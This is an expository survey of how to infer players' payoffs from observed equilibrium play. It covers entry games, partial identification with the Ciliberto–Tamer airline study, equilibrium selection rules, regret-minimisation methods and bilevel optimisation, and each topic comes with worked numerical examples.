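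They apply their analysis to 2,204 quarterly observations of US airline routes served by both American and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so its behaviour varies little. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had a confidence interval about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing the interval to the width of that range would take about 35 times as much information.

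### Unknown differences between games

Payoffs also differ between markets in ways that the observer can't see. In *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett (2016) assume that these differences are within a known limit, but assume nothing about which equilibrium players choose when there are several. The observer sees a correlated equilibrium in each of several versions of a two-player game, and may also know some of the payoff changes between versions. A game is consistent with the observations if payoff changes within the limit would make each observed distribution an equilibrium.

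For example, suppose d_O and d_E can each differ from their underlying values by up to 0.05 in each period, before adding the subsidy. The equation for each period then only has to hold to within 0.05. With entry rates of 2/3 and 0.767, d_O could be anywhere from 1.28 to 2.72. This range is wide because the observer infers payoffs from a small difference between entry rates, which magnifies errors. A subsidy of 0.9 would raise the entry rate to 0.967 and narrow the range to 1.73–2.27.

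The limits on the differences are linear or quadratic, so standard software can search the set of consistent games quickly, even when the games are large. Ziani and colleagues also calculate the set's diameter, which is the largest difference in any one payoff between two consistent games. If the diameter is large, no method can reliably recover the true game from those observations.

In simulations of an entry game, a firm earned 5 if it entered alone and lost 10 if its rival also entered. The observer saw 500 altered versions of the game. The set of payoffs consistent with the observed play grew as the unknown differences between versions became larger. Larger known changes helped to centre the set on the true payoffs, because they led the firms to play new equilibria. The method also ruled out all zero-sum games, and games close to zero-sum, as explanations of the observations.

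Recovery was much easier in a simulation with ten firms choosing how much to produce. The observer knew how the price depended on total output and had to find each firm's cost per unit, which averaged about 0.01. The diameter was about a third of that cost with one observation, about 3% with ten, and below 1% with 100. A firm that chooses its output freely produces until the revenue from a little more output equals the cost of producing it. Since the observer can calculate that revenue, each observation directly gives the firm's cost in that version of the game.

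### Avoiding trivial answers

Without known payoff changes or other information about payoffs, Ziani and colleagues' method might return constant payoffs, which fit any observations. Ziani (2017), a thesis with the same title, rules this out by requiring players to strictly prefer some of their observed actions. He scales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and sets a minimum for total strictness, which is the sum of how much a player would lose on average by switching away from each observed action.

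A stricter requirement can make the fit worse. Suppose firm 2 is out in two towns, and firm 1 enters one town but not the other. The same constant payoffs fit both towns. But if firm 1 strictly prefers its choice in at least one town, the towns' payoffs must differ. The squared differences from the underlying game must add up to at least 0.01 for a total strictness of 0.2, and at least 0.04 for 0.4. Ziani proves that, in general, once the requirement is too strict for a single game to fit every observation exactly, doubling it at least quadruples the squared differences. He also gives an upper bound on how fast they can grow.

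Requiring too much strictness can exclude the true payoffs even when a single game fits exactly. When a coin toss decides which firm enters, firm 1's total strictness is (d_O − d_E)/2. The original payoffs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, give d_O = 2/3 and d_E = −1/3, so the strictness is 1/2. An observer who requires the largest possible strictness, 1, gets d_O = 1 and d_E = −1, and wrongly concludes that a firm would lose as much by competing as it would earn by entering alone.

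The requirement can't be used when every observation is a mixed Nash equilibrium in which players use all their actions, as when both firms enter two-thirds of the time. Each firm must then be indifferent between entering and staying out, so no payoffs can make either choice strictly better.

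## What if the observer does not know which equilibrium was played?

Suppose many towns have the payoffs of the entry game, and firm 1 has the market to itself in half of them and firm 2 in the other half. An observer who records only how often each firm enters gets a rate of 1/2 for both. If the observer assumes the firms played the mixed equilibrium, each must be indifferent between entering and staying out when its rival enters half the time, so d_O/2 + d_E/2 = 0. The observer would conclude that a firm loses as much by entering against its rival as it gains by entering alone, when it actually loses half as much.

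With the sixty–forty split from the first section, the same calculation puts firm 1's loss at 1.5 times its gain and firm 2's at two-thirds of its gain, although the firms are identical.

This mistake can be detected from the joint outcomes, because if the firms entered independently, both would sometimes enter, and here that never happens. An observer who assumes only that play is a correlated equilibrium, which allows for mixtures of Nash equilibria, would avoid the mistake and correctly conclude that d_O ≥ 0 and d_E ≤ 0.

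The problem is harder when payoffs also differ between towns in ways the observer can't see. Firm 1 may be alone in a town because firm 2 could never make money there, or because the firms settled on one of two possible equilibria. Economists who study entry usually have this kind of data.

### A model that leaves the choice of equilibrium open

In 1989 Boyan Jovanovic gave an example of what an observer can still learn. De Paula retells it, and we can restate it with two shops on an empty street. A shop that opens alone loses an amount drawn at random between 0 and 1. If both open, each earns δ more than it would alone, where δ is less than 1. Both staying closed is always an equilibrium. Both opening is another if neither shop's loss exceeds δ, which has probability δ².

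If both shops open on 16% of streets, δ² must be at least 0.16, so δ is at least 0.4. The data fit δ = 0.4 if both shops open wherever both can profit from doing so, and δ = 0.8 if both open on only a quarter of those streets. Every δ from 0.4 to 1 fits under some selection rule.

In 2003 Elie Tamer called models without a selection rule "incomplete" and showed that their lists of possible outcomes are enough to restrict the payoffs.

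*Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) uses an entry game simple enough to solve by hand. Firm i gains eᵢ if it enters alone and eᵢ − tᵢ if its rival enters too. The values of e₁ and e₂ vary across markets, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The firms know e₁ and e₂, but the observer does not. The observer wants to find t₁ and t₂, the amounts each firm loses when its rival also enters, which are the same in every market and lie between 0 and 1. Only pure equilibria count for now.

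| Gains in the market | Pure equilibria | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ ≥ t₁ and e₂ ≥ t₂ | Both enter | (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) |
| e₁ ≥ t₁ and e₂ < t₂ | Only firm 1 enters | (1 − t₁)t₂ |
| e₁ < t₁ and e₂ ≥ t₂ | Only firm 2 enters | t₁(1 − t₂) |
| e₁ < t₁ and e₂ < t₂ | Either firm enters alone | t₁t₂ |

The probability that both firms enter doesn't depend on how the firms choose between equilibria, so

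P(both) = (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂).

The probability that only firm 1 enters does depend on it. If firm 2 gets every market in the last row, P(only firm 1) is (1 − t₁)t₂. If firm 1 gets them all, it is (1 − t₁)t₂ + t₁t₂ = t₂. Therefore

(1 − t₁)t₂ ≤ P(only firm 1) ≤ t₂.

Now suppose both firms enter in 25% of markets, only firm 1 in 37.5% and only firm 2 in 37.5%. The upper bound gives t₂ ≥ 0.375. Since (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) = 0.25, the lower bound becomes (1 − t₁) − 0.25 ≤ 0.375, which gives t₁ ≥ 0.375. If either t₁ or t₂ is 0.375, the equation for P(both) makes the other 0.6. The pairs (t₁, t₂) that fit therefore form an arc from (0.6, 0.375) to (0.375, 0.6), passing through (0.5, 0.5).

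Because gains are uniform between 0 and 1, t₁ is also the share of markets in which firm 1 would lose money by competing. The observer learns that this share is between 37.5% and 60%. If firm 1's share is near the top of that range, firm 2's must be near the bottom.

Such a set can also be empty, and *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* points out that the observer should then reject the model. The model in this example is hard to reject, because some point on an arc fits any shares as long as at least one firm enters every market. A single market with no firms would refute it, since a lone entrant always gains.

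### Counting the entrants

In the last row of the table, the number of entrants is certain, but which firm enters is not. Bresnahan and Reiss therefore avoided the question of equilibrium selection in their work on local markets, such as those for car dealers, by modelling how many firms enter rather than which ones. Steven Berry did the same for airlines in 1992.

In the example, the share of markets with both firms gives the observer only one equation, (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) = 0.25. If the observer assumes that the firms are alike, then t₁ = t₂ = 0.5. If they may differ, the observer needs something that changes one firm's payoff but not the other's. Suppose the government pays firm 1 a subsidy of 0.1 for entering. Firm 1 can then profit despite competition with probability 1 − t₁ + 0.1, so the share of markets with both firms rises by 0.1 · (1 − t₂). If that share rises from 25% to 30%, then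 t₂ = 0.5, and the first equation gives t₁ = 0.5. The observer can work this out without knowing how the firms choose between equilibria.

The subsidy's effect is also fairly predictable before anyone tries it. Along the whole arc, the new share of markets with two firms lies between 29% and 31.25%. This range is narrow even though the data leave a wide range for each firm's loss from competition.

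Tamer's 2003 paper proves a more general version, using a variable that shifts payoffs and takes extreme values. In markets where this variable keeps firm 2 out for certain, firm 1 has no rival to consider. Few markets are that extreme, and estimates that rely on them improve slowly as the sample grows.

Counting fails when equilibria differ in the number of entrants. In Jovanovic's example, the equilibria have either two shops or none, and grouping those outcomes together leaves one category that covers every street. It can also fail when entry always hurts rivals, as long as some firms hurt them more than others. Consider a market with one large airline and two small ones:

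- A small airline earns 2 alone, 1 alongside the other small airline, and −1 if the large one is present.
- The large airline earns 3 alone, 1 against one small airline, and −1 against two.

The large airline entering alone is an equilibrium, because any small airline that joined it would lose 1. The two small airlines entering together is another, because the large one would lose 1 by joining them. One equilibrium has one firm and the other has two. To rule out cases like this, a researcher who counts entrants has to assume that all rivals reduce a firm's profit by the same amount.

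### Using everything the model implies

The bounds on P(only firm 1) come from a single outcome, whose frequency can't be lower than the probability that it is the only equilibrium, or higher than the probability that it is one of the equilibria. In a game with two firms and two actions, such bounds use all the information in the model. In larger games, they can allow payoffs that don't fit the data under any selection rule.

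For example, suppose four firms consider entering markets that each have room for only one firm. In half the markets only firms 1 and 2 could profit, and in the other half only firms 3 and 4 could, but the observer can't tell which markets are which. Each firm could serve anywhere from none to half of the markets. If the observer sees firm 1 serving half of all the markets and firm 2 serving the rest, every firm is within its bounds, but the model can't produce these data because firms 1 and 2 together can serve at most half of the markets.

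A sharp set contains every payoff that fits the data under some selection rule, and no others. Arie Beresteanu, Ilya Molchanov and Francesca Molinari, and separately Alfred Galichon and Marc Henry, found practical ways to describe it in 2011. With pure equilibria, payoffs belong to the sharp set when

P(the outcome is in K) ≤ P(at least one equilibrium is in K) for every group K of outcomes.

In the four-firm example, the group of firms 1 and 2 violates this condition, since 1 is greater than 1/2. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* stresses that the researcher no longer has to search through selection rules. That search would be endless, because the rule could depend in any way on things the firms know and the researcher doesn't.

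Mixed equilibria need a different test, because the observed outcome is then only a random draw from an equilibrium. Beresteanu and colleagues give each outcome y a weight w(y), and compare the average weight in the data with the highest that any equilibrium could offer in each market:

Σ_y w(y)·P(y) ≤ E[max over equilibria q of Σ_y w(y)·q(y)] for all weights w.

Here E is the average over the gains that the observer can't see. For given payoffs, standard software can find the weights that come closest to violating this inequality. *An Adversarial Approach for Models with a Linear-in-Measures Representation* (2026) shows that a finite series of linear programs can approximate an equivalent test as closely as desired. The researcher can also add assumptions about selection, such as that the two pure equilibria are equally likely.

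Allowing mixed equilibria doesn't change the arc in the example, because firms that mix sometimes leave the market empty, and the data contain no empty markets.

The same test works for correlated equilibrium if q ranges over correlated equilibria, and the answer does change. In a market where either firm could be the only entrant, a mediator could sometimes send both in. The obedience inequalities limit the probability of this to 1/(t₁/e₁ + t₂/e₂ − 1), which averages about 0.29 over such markets. Some of the 25% of markets with two firms could therefore be ones where neither firm would knowingly enter against the other. If the two firms have equal losses, only t = 0.5 fits under Nash equilibrium, but any t from 0.5 to about 0.64 or above about 0.92 fits under correlated equilibrium. The high values fit because two competing firms would then almost always lose money, so in nearly every market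 a mediator could sometimes send both in.

### Six airlines and 2,742 markets

*Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) applies the approach with bounds on single outcomes to US air travel in the second quarter of 2001. Each market is a trip between two airports, in either direction and with or without a change of planes. The six players are American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of medium-sized airlines and a group of small low-cost carriers. Each player is either in or out of a market, so each market has 64 possible outcomes.

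Each airline's profit depends on which rivals serve the route, population, income, the length of the route, the detour through the airline's nearest hub, and the airline's share of the routes at both airports, which Ciliberto and Tamer call airport presence. The detour serves as a payoff shifter because it affects only the airline's own profit. The rest of profit is a random shock that the airlines know and the researchers don't.

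For each candidate set of payoffs, Ciliberto and Tamer proceeded as follows:

1. Draw many random shocks for each market and, for each draw, find all the pure equilibria.
2. If there is only one equilibrium, add it to both the lower and the upper bound for that outcome. If there are several, add each only to the upper bound for its own outcome.
3. Measure how far the observed frequencies of the 64 outcomes fall outside these bounds.

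They then reported ranges that contain every set of payoffs the data could not reject at the 95% level. Profits are on an arbitrary scale, so only comparisons between the numbers matter.

When all rivals have the same effect, as in Berry's model, the estimated effect of one more rival on profit is between −14.2 and −10.6. When Ciliberto and Tamer let the effects differ, American's effect on other airlines is between −10.9 and −8.8, and that of the small low-cost carriers is between −19.6 and −14.6. The ranges for American and the low-cost carriers don't overlap, so the assumption of equal effects, which is needed for counting entrants, looks wrong for this industry. Other estimates also change, with the effect of route length falling from between 4.4 and 7.0 to between 0.1 and 1.0.

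| Estimated model | Markets with equilibria that differ in who enters | Markets with equilibria that differ in how many enter |
|---|---|---|
| All rivals have the same effect | 84% | 0% |
| Each rival has its own effect | 95% | 52% |

The zero in the first row follows from the model's assumptions. Once rivals can differ, a researcher who counts entrants would face more than one possible count in about half of the markets.

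Other estimates fit what people know about the industry. Large national carriers are more likely to serve longer routes, while Southwest is less likely to. The more routes an airline already flies from an airport, the more its presence deters rivals there. Delta's entry lowers the probability that American serves a market by as much as 33%, but lowers it by only about 3% for the small low-cost carriers.

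The model's fit is modest. In about a third of markets, the observed outcome is one of the equilibria that the estimated model predicts, and even this test is lenient because the model predicts several equilibria in most markets. Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds also cover only single outcomes, so with six players some of the payoffs that satisfy them may lie outside the sharp set. A full check would cover every group of the 64 outcomes, which is 2⁶⁴ groups, or about 18 billion billion.

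Ciliberto and Tamer also simulated the end of the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that barred most flights from Dallas's Love Field airport to places beyond the nearby states. In the simulation, the probability that a market from Love Field has no carrier falls by about 0.64. This is their firmest prediction because rivals always lower each other's profits, so an empty market is never one of several equilibria and its probability has a single value rather than bounds. For individual airlines, they predict only maximum changes. Southwest, for example, might enter up to 47% of these markets. After Congress partly repealed the law in 2006, Southwest began selling connecting trips to 43 cities outside the old limits, which supports the direction of the prediction but not its size.

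The study treats each airline's network as fixed and leaves out fares. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2021) added fares in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* and found that ignoring airlines' choice of routes distorts estimates of how passengers respond to fares. When they simulated a merger between American and US Airways, the outcome depended on how they combined the two airlines' characteristics.

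### Assuming one equilibrium in the data

Many researchers instead assume that markets with the same observable conditions play the same equilibrium, without saying which one. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) needs this assumption for games in which firms enter and leave over time, and notes that it holds automatically when the equilibrium is unique.

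The assumption is most useful when firms don't know each other's profits exactly. In one of de Paula's examples, each firm enters if −3.5 + 10.5p + u ≥ 0, where p is the probability that its rival enters and u is a random shock that only the firm itself sees. The shock has a logistic distribution, so in a symmetric equilibrium

p = 1/(1 + e^(3.5 − 10.5p)).

This equation has three solutions, about 0.047, 0.204 and 0.999. If every market plays the first equilibrium, the observed entry rate of 0.047 is also the probability each firm assigns to its rival entering. The observer can substitute it into both sides of the equation and get a linear equation in the two payoff numbers, whose true values are −3.5 and 10.5. Markets with different conditions provide more of these equations, and the observer does not need to compute the equilibria.

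If half of the markets play the first equilibrium and half play the third, the average entry rate is 0.523, which no firm in any market expects. An observer who assumes this average comes from a single equilibrium, and already knows that the first payoff parameter is −3.5, will estimate the second as 6.9 instead of 10.5.

The assumption that all markets play the same equilibrium is more plausible when they share a history or culture, because the players may then have settled on the same convention. De Paula adds that the equilibrium must not jump when conditions change slightly, because researchers usually estimate entry rates by averaging over similar markets. A jump is likely where a small change in, say, population creates or removes an equilibrium.

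Observing each market many times lets the researcher weaken the assumption. If each town keeps to one equilibrium, the researcher can estimate payoffs town by town, even if different towns play different equilibria. In 2016, Taisuke Otsu, Martin Pesendorfer and Yuya Takahashi devised a test for whether markets play different equilibria. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) cites this test in its study of estimation with several equilibria.

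### Choosing a selection rule in advance

A researcher can also complete the model by stating which equilibrium the players choose. Two standard rules, from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, select the payoff-dominant or the risk-dominant equilibrium. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player earns more in it than in any other. In a two-by-two game with two pure equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the one where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger.

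Payoff dominance can't select an equilibrium in the entry game, because each firm prefers the one in which it is the only entrant. In the example with random gains, risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the two firms' losses from deviating. If only firm 1 enters, it would lose e₁ by leaving and firm 2 would lose t₂ − e₂ by entering. Firm 1 is the risk-dominant entrant when e₁/t₁ is greater than e₂/t₂. The next table applies this rule and four others to the same data, in which 25% of markets have both firms and 37.5% have each firm alone.

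| Rule when either firm could be alone | t₁ | t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 always enters | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| Firm 2 always enters | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| The firm with the higher gain enters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The risk-dominant equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A coin toss decides | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each rule gives an exact answer and fits the data perfectly, so the fit can't show which rule is right. In this model, risk dominance and a coin toss produce the same frequencies whatever t₁ and t₂ are. An observer with a sharp set can at least check whether a rule's answer falls outside it, in which case the rule or some other part of the model is wrong.

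Laboratory experiments provide a more direct test, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each person earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus $0.10 times their own number. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same number, whichever number it is. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for everyone to choose 7, which pays $1.30 each, compared with $0.70 each if everyone chooses 1.

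In the first round, just under a third of the participants chose 7. By the tenth, about 70% chose 1, including at least one person in every group. Someone who chooses 7 rather than 1 gains $0.60 if everyone else chooses 7, and loses $0.60 if anyone chooses 1. In a group of fifteen where the others all choose either 1 or 7, 7 is therefore the better choice only if each of them picks it with a probability of more than about 95%. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7. Payoff dominance predicts 7 for groups of any size, so it fits most of the pairs but not the large groups. Under risk dominance, 1 and 7 are exactly tied for a pair.

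In a 1991 follow-up, the same researchers made earnings depend on the group's median choice. In every group, the median in the last round was the same as in the first. Groups with identical payoffs settled on different numbers because they had started with different medians, and no rule based on payoffs alone could have predicted the difference.

Patrick Bajari, Han Hong and Stephen Ryan (2010) estimated the selection rule along with the payoffs, which requires extra assumptions. In Jovanovic's example, the share of streets with both shops open equals δ² times the probability that the shops choose to open when they can, so one observed number depends on two unknowns. Bajari and colleagues assumed that the rule depends on only a few features of the payoffs, and got more equations from differences between markets. A wrong assumption about the rule will distort the estimated payoffs. De Paula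 adds that a policy could change the rule, since anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them to play it.

### Several equilibria as evidence

An observer who can see that different markets play different equilibria can learn about payoffs from the variety. In the entry game, seeing both pure equilibria gives the signs of d_O and d_E for both firms, while seeing only one gives one of the two signs for each firm.

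A similar idea applies to firms with private shocks. In the example with entry rates of 0.047 and 0.999, suppose firms play each equilibrium in half of the markets. Both firms then enter in about 50% of markets, compared with 27% if their choices were unrelated. In 2012, de Paula and Xun Tang proved more generally that if players' private shocks are independent, their actions are correlated across otherwise identical markets exactly when more than one equilibrium is played. The correlation is positive if players want to act alike and negative if they want to act differently.

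The proof for two players compares two equilibria, with player 2 entering more often in the second. If player 1 gains from player 2's entry, player 1 must also enter more often in the second, so the two entry rates rise and fall together. If player 1 loses from it, the rates move in opposite directions. When the same equilibrium is played in all markets, the correlation is zero, and the sign of the effect of player 2's entry on player 1 cannot be inferred from the data.

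*The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials* (Sweeting, 2009) uses this kind of evidence to study when radio stations schedule their advertising breaks. Stations might want to play commercials at the same time, so that listeners who change station find only more commercials, or at different times, to catch listeners leaving their rivals. If they want to coordinate, stations in some cities may settle on one time and stations in other cities on another. For example, two stations in each city might each choose the earlier of two times with probability 0.7 in half of the cities and 0.3 in the rest. Each time would then be equally common across all cities, but two stations in the same city would match 58% of the time, compared with 50% if every station tossed a coin. Sweeting found that stations do want to play commercials at the same time, though they are far from perfectly coordinated.

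This evidence depends on the private shocks being independent. Suppose the firms do not affect each other's payoffs, but each enters 80% of the time in rich towns and 20% in poor ones. If half of the towns are rich, both firms enter in 34% of towns, compared with 25% if their choices were unrelated. An observer who can't tell rich towns from poor ones would conclude that the firms benefit from each other's presence.

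## When is fitting payoffs easy to compute, and when does it become a two-level (bilevel) problem?

Fitting payoffs takes little computation when the observer knows the whole equilibrium. It becomes harder when the observer sees only part of the play, records it with errors, or needs a game whose predicted play matches the data. The computer then has to search for payoffs and an equilibrium at the same time.

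### A known equilibrium leads to a linear program

A linear program is a search for numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities and make a weighted sum as small as possible. As the first section explained, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the payoffs once the observer knows the probabilities, so a linear program can find payoffs that fit. With two players and ten actions each, each player's 100 payoffs must satisfy 90 obedience inequalities.

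The observer can also choose what the program minimises, which picks one set of payoffs from all those that fit. To avoid constant payoffs, Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest choosing the non-negative payoffs with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. But entropy is highest when all the payoffs are equal, so this rule would select constant payoffs.

### Games with many players

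A game with 20 firms and two actions each has 2²⁰ outcomes, so a full table would need about 21 million payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore study succinct games, in which a short list of numbers determines every payoff. If each firm's payoff depends only on its own action and those of two neighbours, eight numbers per firm are enough, 160 in total.

In the games they consider, each number is the value of an event, such as "I enter and both neighbours stay out", and a player's payoff is the sum of the values of the events that occur. The equilibrium inequalities are still linear in these values, but the coefficient of each value is a sum over all the ways the other players could bring the event about, and there may be too many to list. A game has the summation property if a computer can calculate these sums quickly when the players act independently.

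Suppose that 20 firms consider one market, and an entrant's profit v(L) depends only on the number of entrants, L. A firm that mixes must be indifferent between entering and earning 0, so

Σ_L (probability that L − 1 rivals enter) · v(L) = 0.

The 19 rivals can combine their choices in 524,288 ways, but the computer can add the rivals one at a time. If the next rival enters with probability q, then

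new chance of k entrants = q · (old chance of k − 1) + (1 − q) · (old chance of k).

If one rival enters half the time, the chances of zero and one entrants are both 1/2. Adding a second rival that enters a third of the time makes the chances of zero, one and two entrants 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Adding 19 rivals one at a time in this way takes 209 probability updates.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that the summation property holds for games on networks, congestion games like this one, scheduling games and several other families. In all of them, the time needed to fit payoffs grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, provided the observed equilibrium has a short description. Independent strategies have one, and so does a mixture of a modest number of them, but an arbitrary correlated equilibrium of 20 firms could need a million probabilities.

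### When the observer doesn't know who affects whom

The problem becomes NP-hard if the observer must also work out the structure of the game. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove this using 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause is a condition such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

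They turn each clause into a game. Each variable has a player, who chooses "true" or "false", and one extra player, the hub, has only one action. In each game, the hub affects the payoff of exactly one of the three players whose variables appear in the clause, and the observer doesn't know which one. A player's payoffs are the same in every game, apart from whether the hub affects them.

The observed play is as follows:

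- A player whose variable appears in the clause chooses the value that would satisfy it.
- A player whose variable doesn't appear chooses "true" in one such game and "false" in the others.

Every variable is missing from at least two clauses, so each player sometimes chooses "true" and sometimes "false" when the hub doesn't affect them. They must be indifferent between the two values in those games. Kuleshov and Schrijvers rule out players who are always indifferent, so each player must strictly prefer one value when the hub does affect them. The hub can therefore affect a player only in games where they choose their preferred value. Finding a consistent set of links is then the same as finding values that satisfy every clause.

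With 50 clauses there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible sets of links. Once the observer knows the links, the payoffs are easy to find.

### Reducing regret step by step

An observer can also start with a guess and keep adjusting the payoffs to reduce the players' regret. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, write this as

min over θ, max over y, of Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, s₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(s; θ)].

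Here s is the observed play, θ is the list of unknown payoffs, and yᵢ is a strategy player i could switch to. We choose θ to minimize total regret when the deviations yᵢ are chosen to maximize it. If some payoffs fit the observed play exactly, the minimum total regret is zero, and the solutions are all the payoffs that do.

Suppose each firm in the entry game enters two-thirds of the time, and the observer knows that d_E = −1. A firm's expected gain from entering is g = (d_O − 2)/3. If g is positive, the firm should always enter, and its regret is g/3 because it stays out a third of the time. If g is negative, it should never enter, and its regret is −2g/3 because it enters two-thirds of the time. Regret therefore falls linearly from 2/3 at d_O = −1 to zero at the correct value, d_O = 2, then rises linearly to 1/3 at d_O = 5. Starting from any wrong guess, we can find the correct value by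 moving d_O in the direction that lowers regret.

This works because regret is convex in the payoffs, so a search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. It holds for every game with finitely many actions, provided that payoffs are linear in θ. Goktas and colleagues take small steps on both sides of the contest and average the results. The number of steps needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. They also extend the method to games with many periods, but there their bound on the number of steps grows like 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 1,000.

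The observer never has to compute an equilibrium, because the other players' strategies stay fixed at those observed. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact to split the problem into a separate one-person problem for each player.

Low regret doesn't mean the payoffs are right. Goktas and colleagues simulated 500 markets in which buyers spend a budget on goods they are willing to swap at fixed rates. When only the budgets were unknown, the method recovered them in every market. When the buyers' tastes were also unknown, it recovered the true values in only 12% of markets, although average regret was 0.012.

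### Data with errors

A small error in the data can leave no payoffs that fit exactly. Suppose an observer assumes that both firms have the same payoffs, and sees firm 1 enter in 65% of months and firm 2 in 69%. For firm 1 to be indifferent, d_O must be 0.69/0.31 = 2.23 times −d_E. For firm 2 to be indifferent, it must be 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 times −d_E. Only zero gains satisfy both, so the observer has to choose the payoffs that come closest, and that choice depends on the measure of closeness.

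Suppose a single firm sells at a fixed price of 1 and pays a·y²/2 to produce y units. Its marginal profit is 1 − a·y, so it produces 1/a units. The true value of a is 1, so the firm produces 1 unit, but the observer records 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half.

| What the observer minimises | Estimate of a | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Average square of 1 − a·y, the violation of the condition for an optimum | 0.80 | 1.25 |
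| Average regret | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Average squared distance between recorded and predicted output | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More data would not correct the first two estimates, because each output would still appear in half of the records. Both methods penalise a high recorded output more when a is large, so their estimates of a are too low. The third method finds the output closest to the records on average, and the errors cancel.

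Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, study this problem for single decision-makers, such as a homeowner who adjusts the air conditioning to the weather. They prove that existing convex methods, which measure how far the data violate the conditions for an optimum, can converge to wrong values. Minimising the distance to the nearest optimal choice converges to the right values under suitable conditions, but is NP-hard in general. In a simulation with noisy data in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025), as the data grew from 100 to 1,000 observations, one measure of prediction error fell from 0.03 to zero when minimising distance, but only from 0.14 to 0.07 when minimising regret.

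In a game, the prediction is an equilibrium, so measuring how far observed play is from the prediction means finding the equilibria of every candidate game. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) call this largely intractable in practice and minimise regret instead. Low regret does not guarantee a small distance to equilibrium in general, but they prove that it does if the game satisfies a strong enough version of the monotonicity condition described earlier, which also ensures that there is only one equilibrium.

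### The bilevel problem

An optimisation problem is bilevel if one of its constraints is that some of the variables solve a second optimisation problem. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) traces the idea to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied a large firm that can anticipate a smaller one's reaction. The two firms that sell at a price of 12 − x₁ − x₂ and have no costs each produce 4 and earn 16 if they decide at the same time. If firm 1 decides first, its problem is bilevel, because x₂ must maximise firm 2's profit given x₁. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will respond with (12 − x₁)/2, so it does best to produce 6. Firm 2 then produces 3, and they earn 18 and 9 respectively.

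When an observer fits payoffs, the upper level is the observer's choice of payoffs and the lower level is the players' equilibrium:

minimise D(s, ŝ) over θ and s, subject to s being an equilibrium of the game with payoffs θ.

Here ŝ is the observed play and D is the misfit, such as the squared distance between the two.

The observer needs the bilevel formulation when the data don't include the whole equilibrium. Suppose the observer sees that firm 1 enters two-thirds of the time but doesn't see firm 2. Firm 1's indifference condition, (1 − q)·d_O + q·d_E = 0, then multiplies unknown payoffs by firm 2's unknown entry rate q, so a linear program can't solve it. The observer also needs the bilevel formulation when the fitted game has to predict play by itself, for example to show what would happen after a change in payoffs.

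Stackelberg's problem has a clear answer because firm 2 has only one best response to each choice by firm 1. If the lower level has several solutions, Salas notes, the problem is ambiguous until someone states which one counts. There are two standard ways to do so:

- The optimistic version uses the lower-level solution that is best for the upper level. The observer looks for payoffs with at least one equilibrium close to the data.
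- The pessimistic version uses the one that is worst for the upper level. The observer looks for payoffs whose equilibria are all close to the data.

An observer can also assume a selection rule, such as payoff dominance, which fixes one equilibrium for each set of payoffs.

The pessimistic version may have no exact solution. In one of Salas's examples, a leader chooses a number x to minimize |x| + y, and a follower then chooses y between 0 and 1 to maximize x·y. The follower chooses 0 if x is negative and 1 if x is positive, and is indifferent if x = 0. An optimistic leader assumes the follower will choose 0 when indifferent, so the leader chooses x = 0 and expects a total of 0. A pessimistic leader assumes the follower will choose 1, which makes the total 1 at x = 0, so a slightly negative x is better. But moving a negative x closer to zero always reduces the total, so there is no best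 choice.

### One data set, three fits

Two friends each choose between meeting places A and B. Each earns t if they meet at A, 1 if they meet at B, and 0 if they miss each other. An observer sees each friend go to A 70% of the time and wants to find t.

Both players going to B is an equilibrium for any t, and both going to A is an equilibrium if t is at least 0. If t is positive, there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player goes to A with probability p. Going to A then gives a payoff of t·p and going to B gives 1 − p, so each player is indifferent when p = 1/(1 + t). The loss is the squared difference between 0.7 and the predicted probability of going to A.

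| t | Equilibrium closest to the data | Optimistic loss | Loss if the friends choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium | Pessimistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Both at B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | Mixed, A 83% of the time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3/7 | Mixed, A 70% of the time | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | Mixed, A 53% of the time | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
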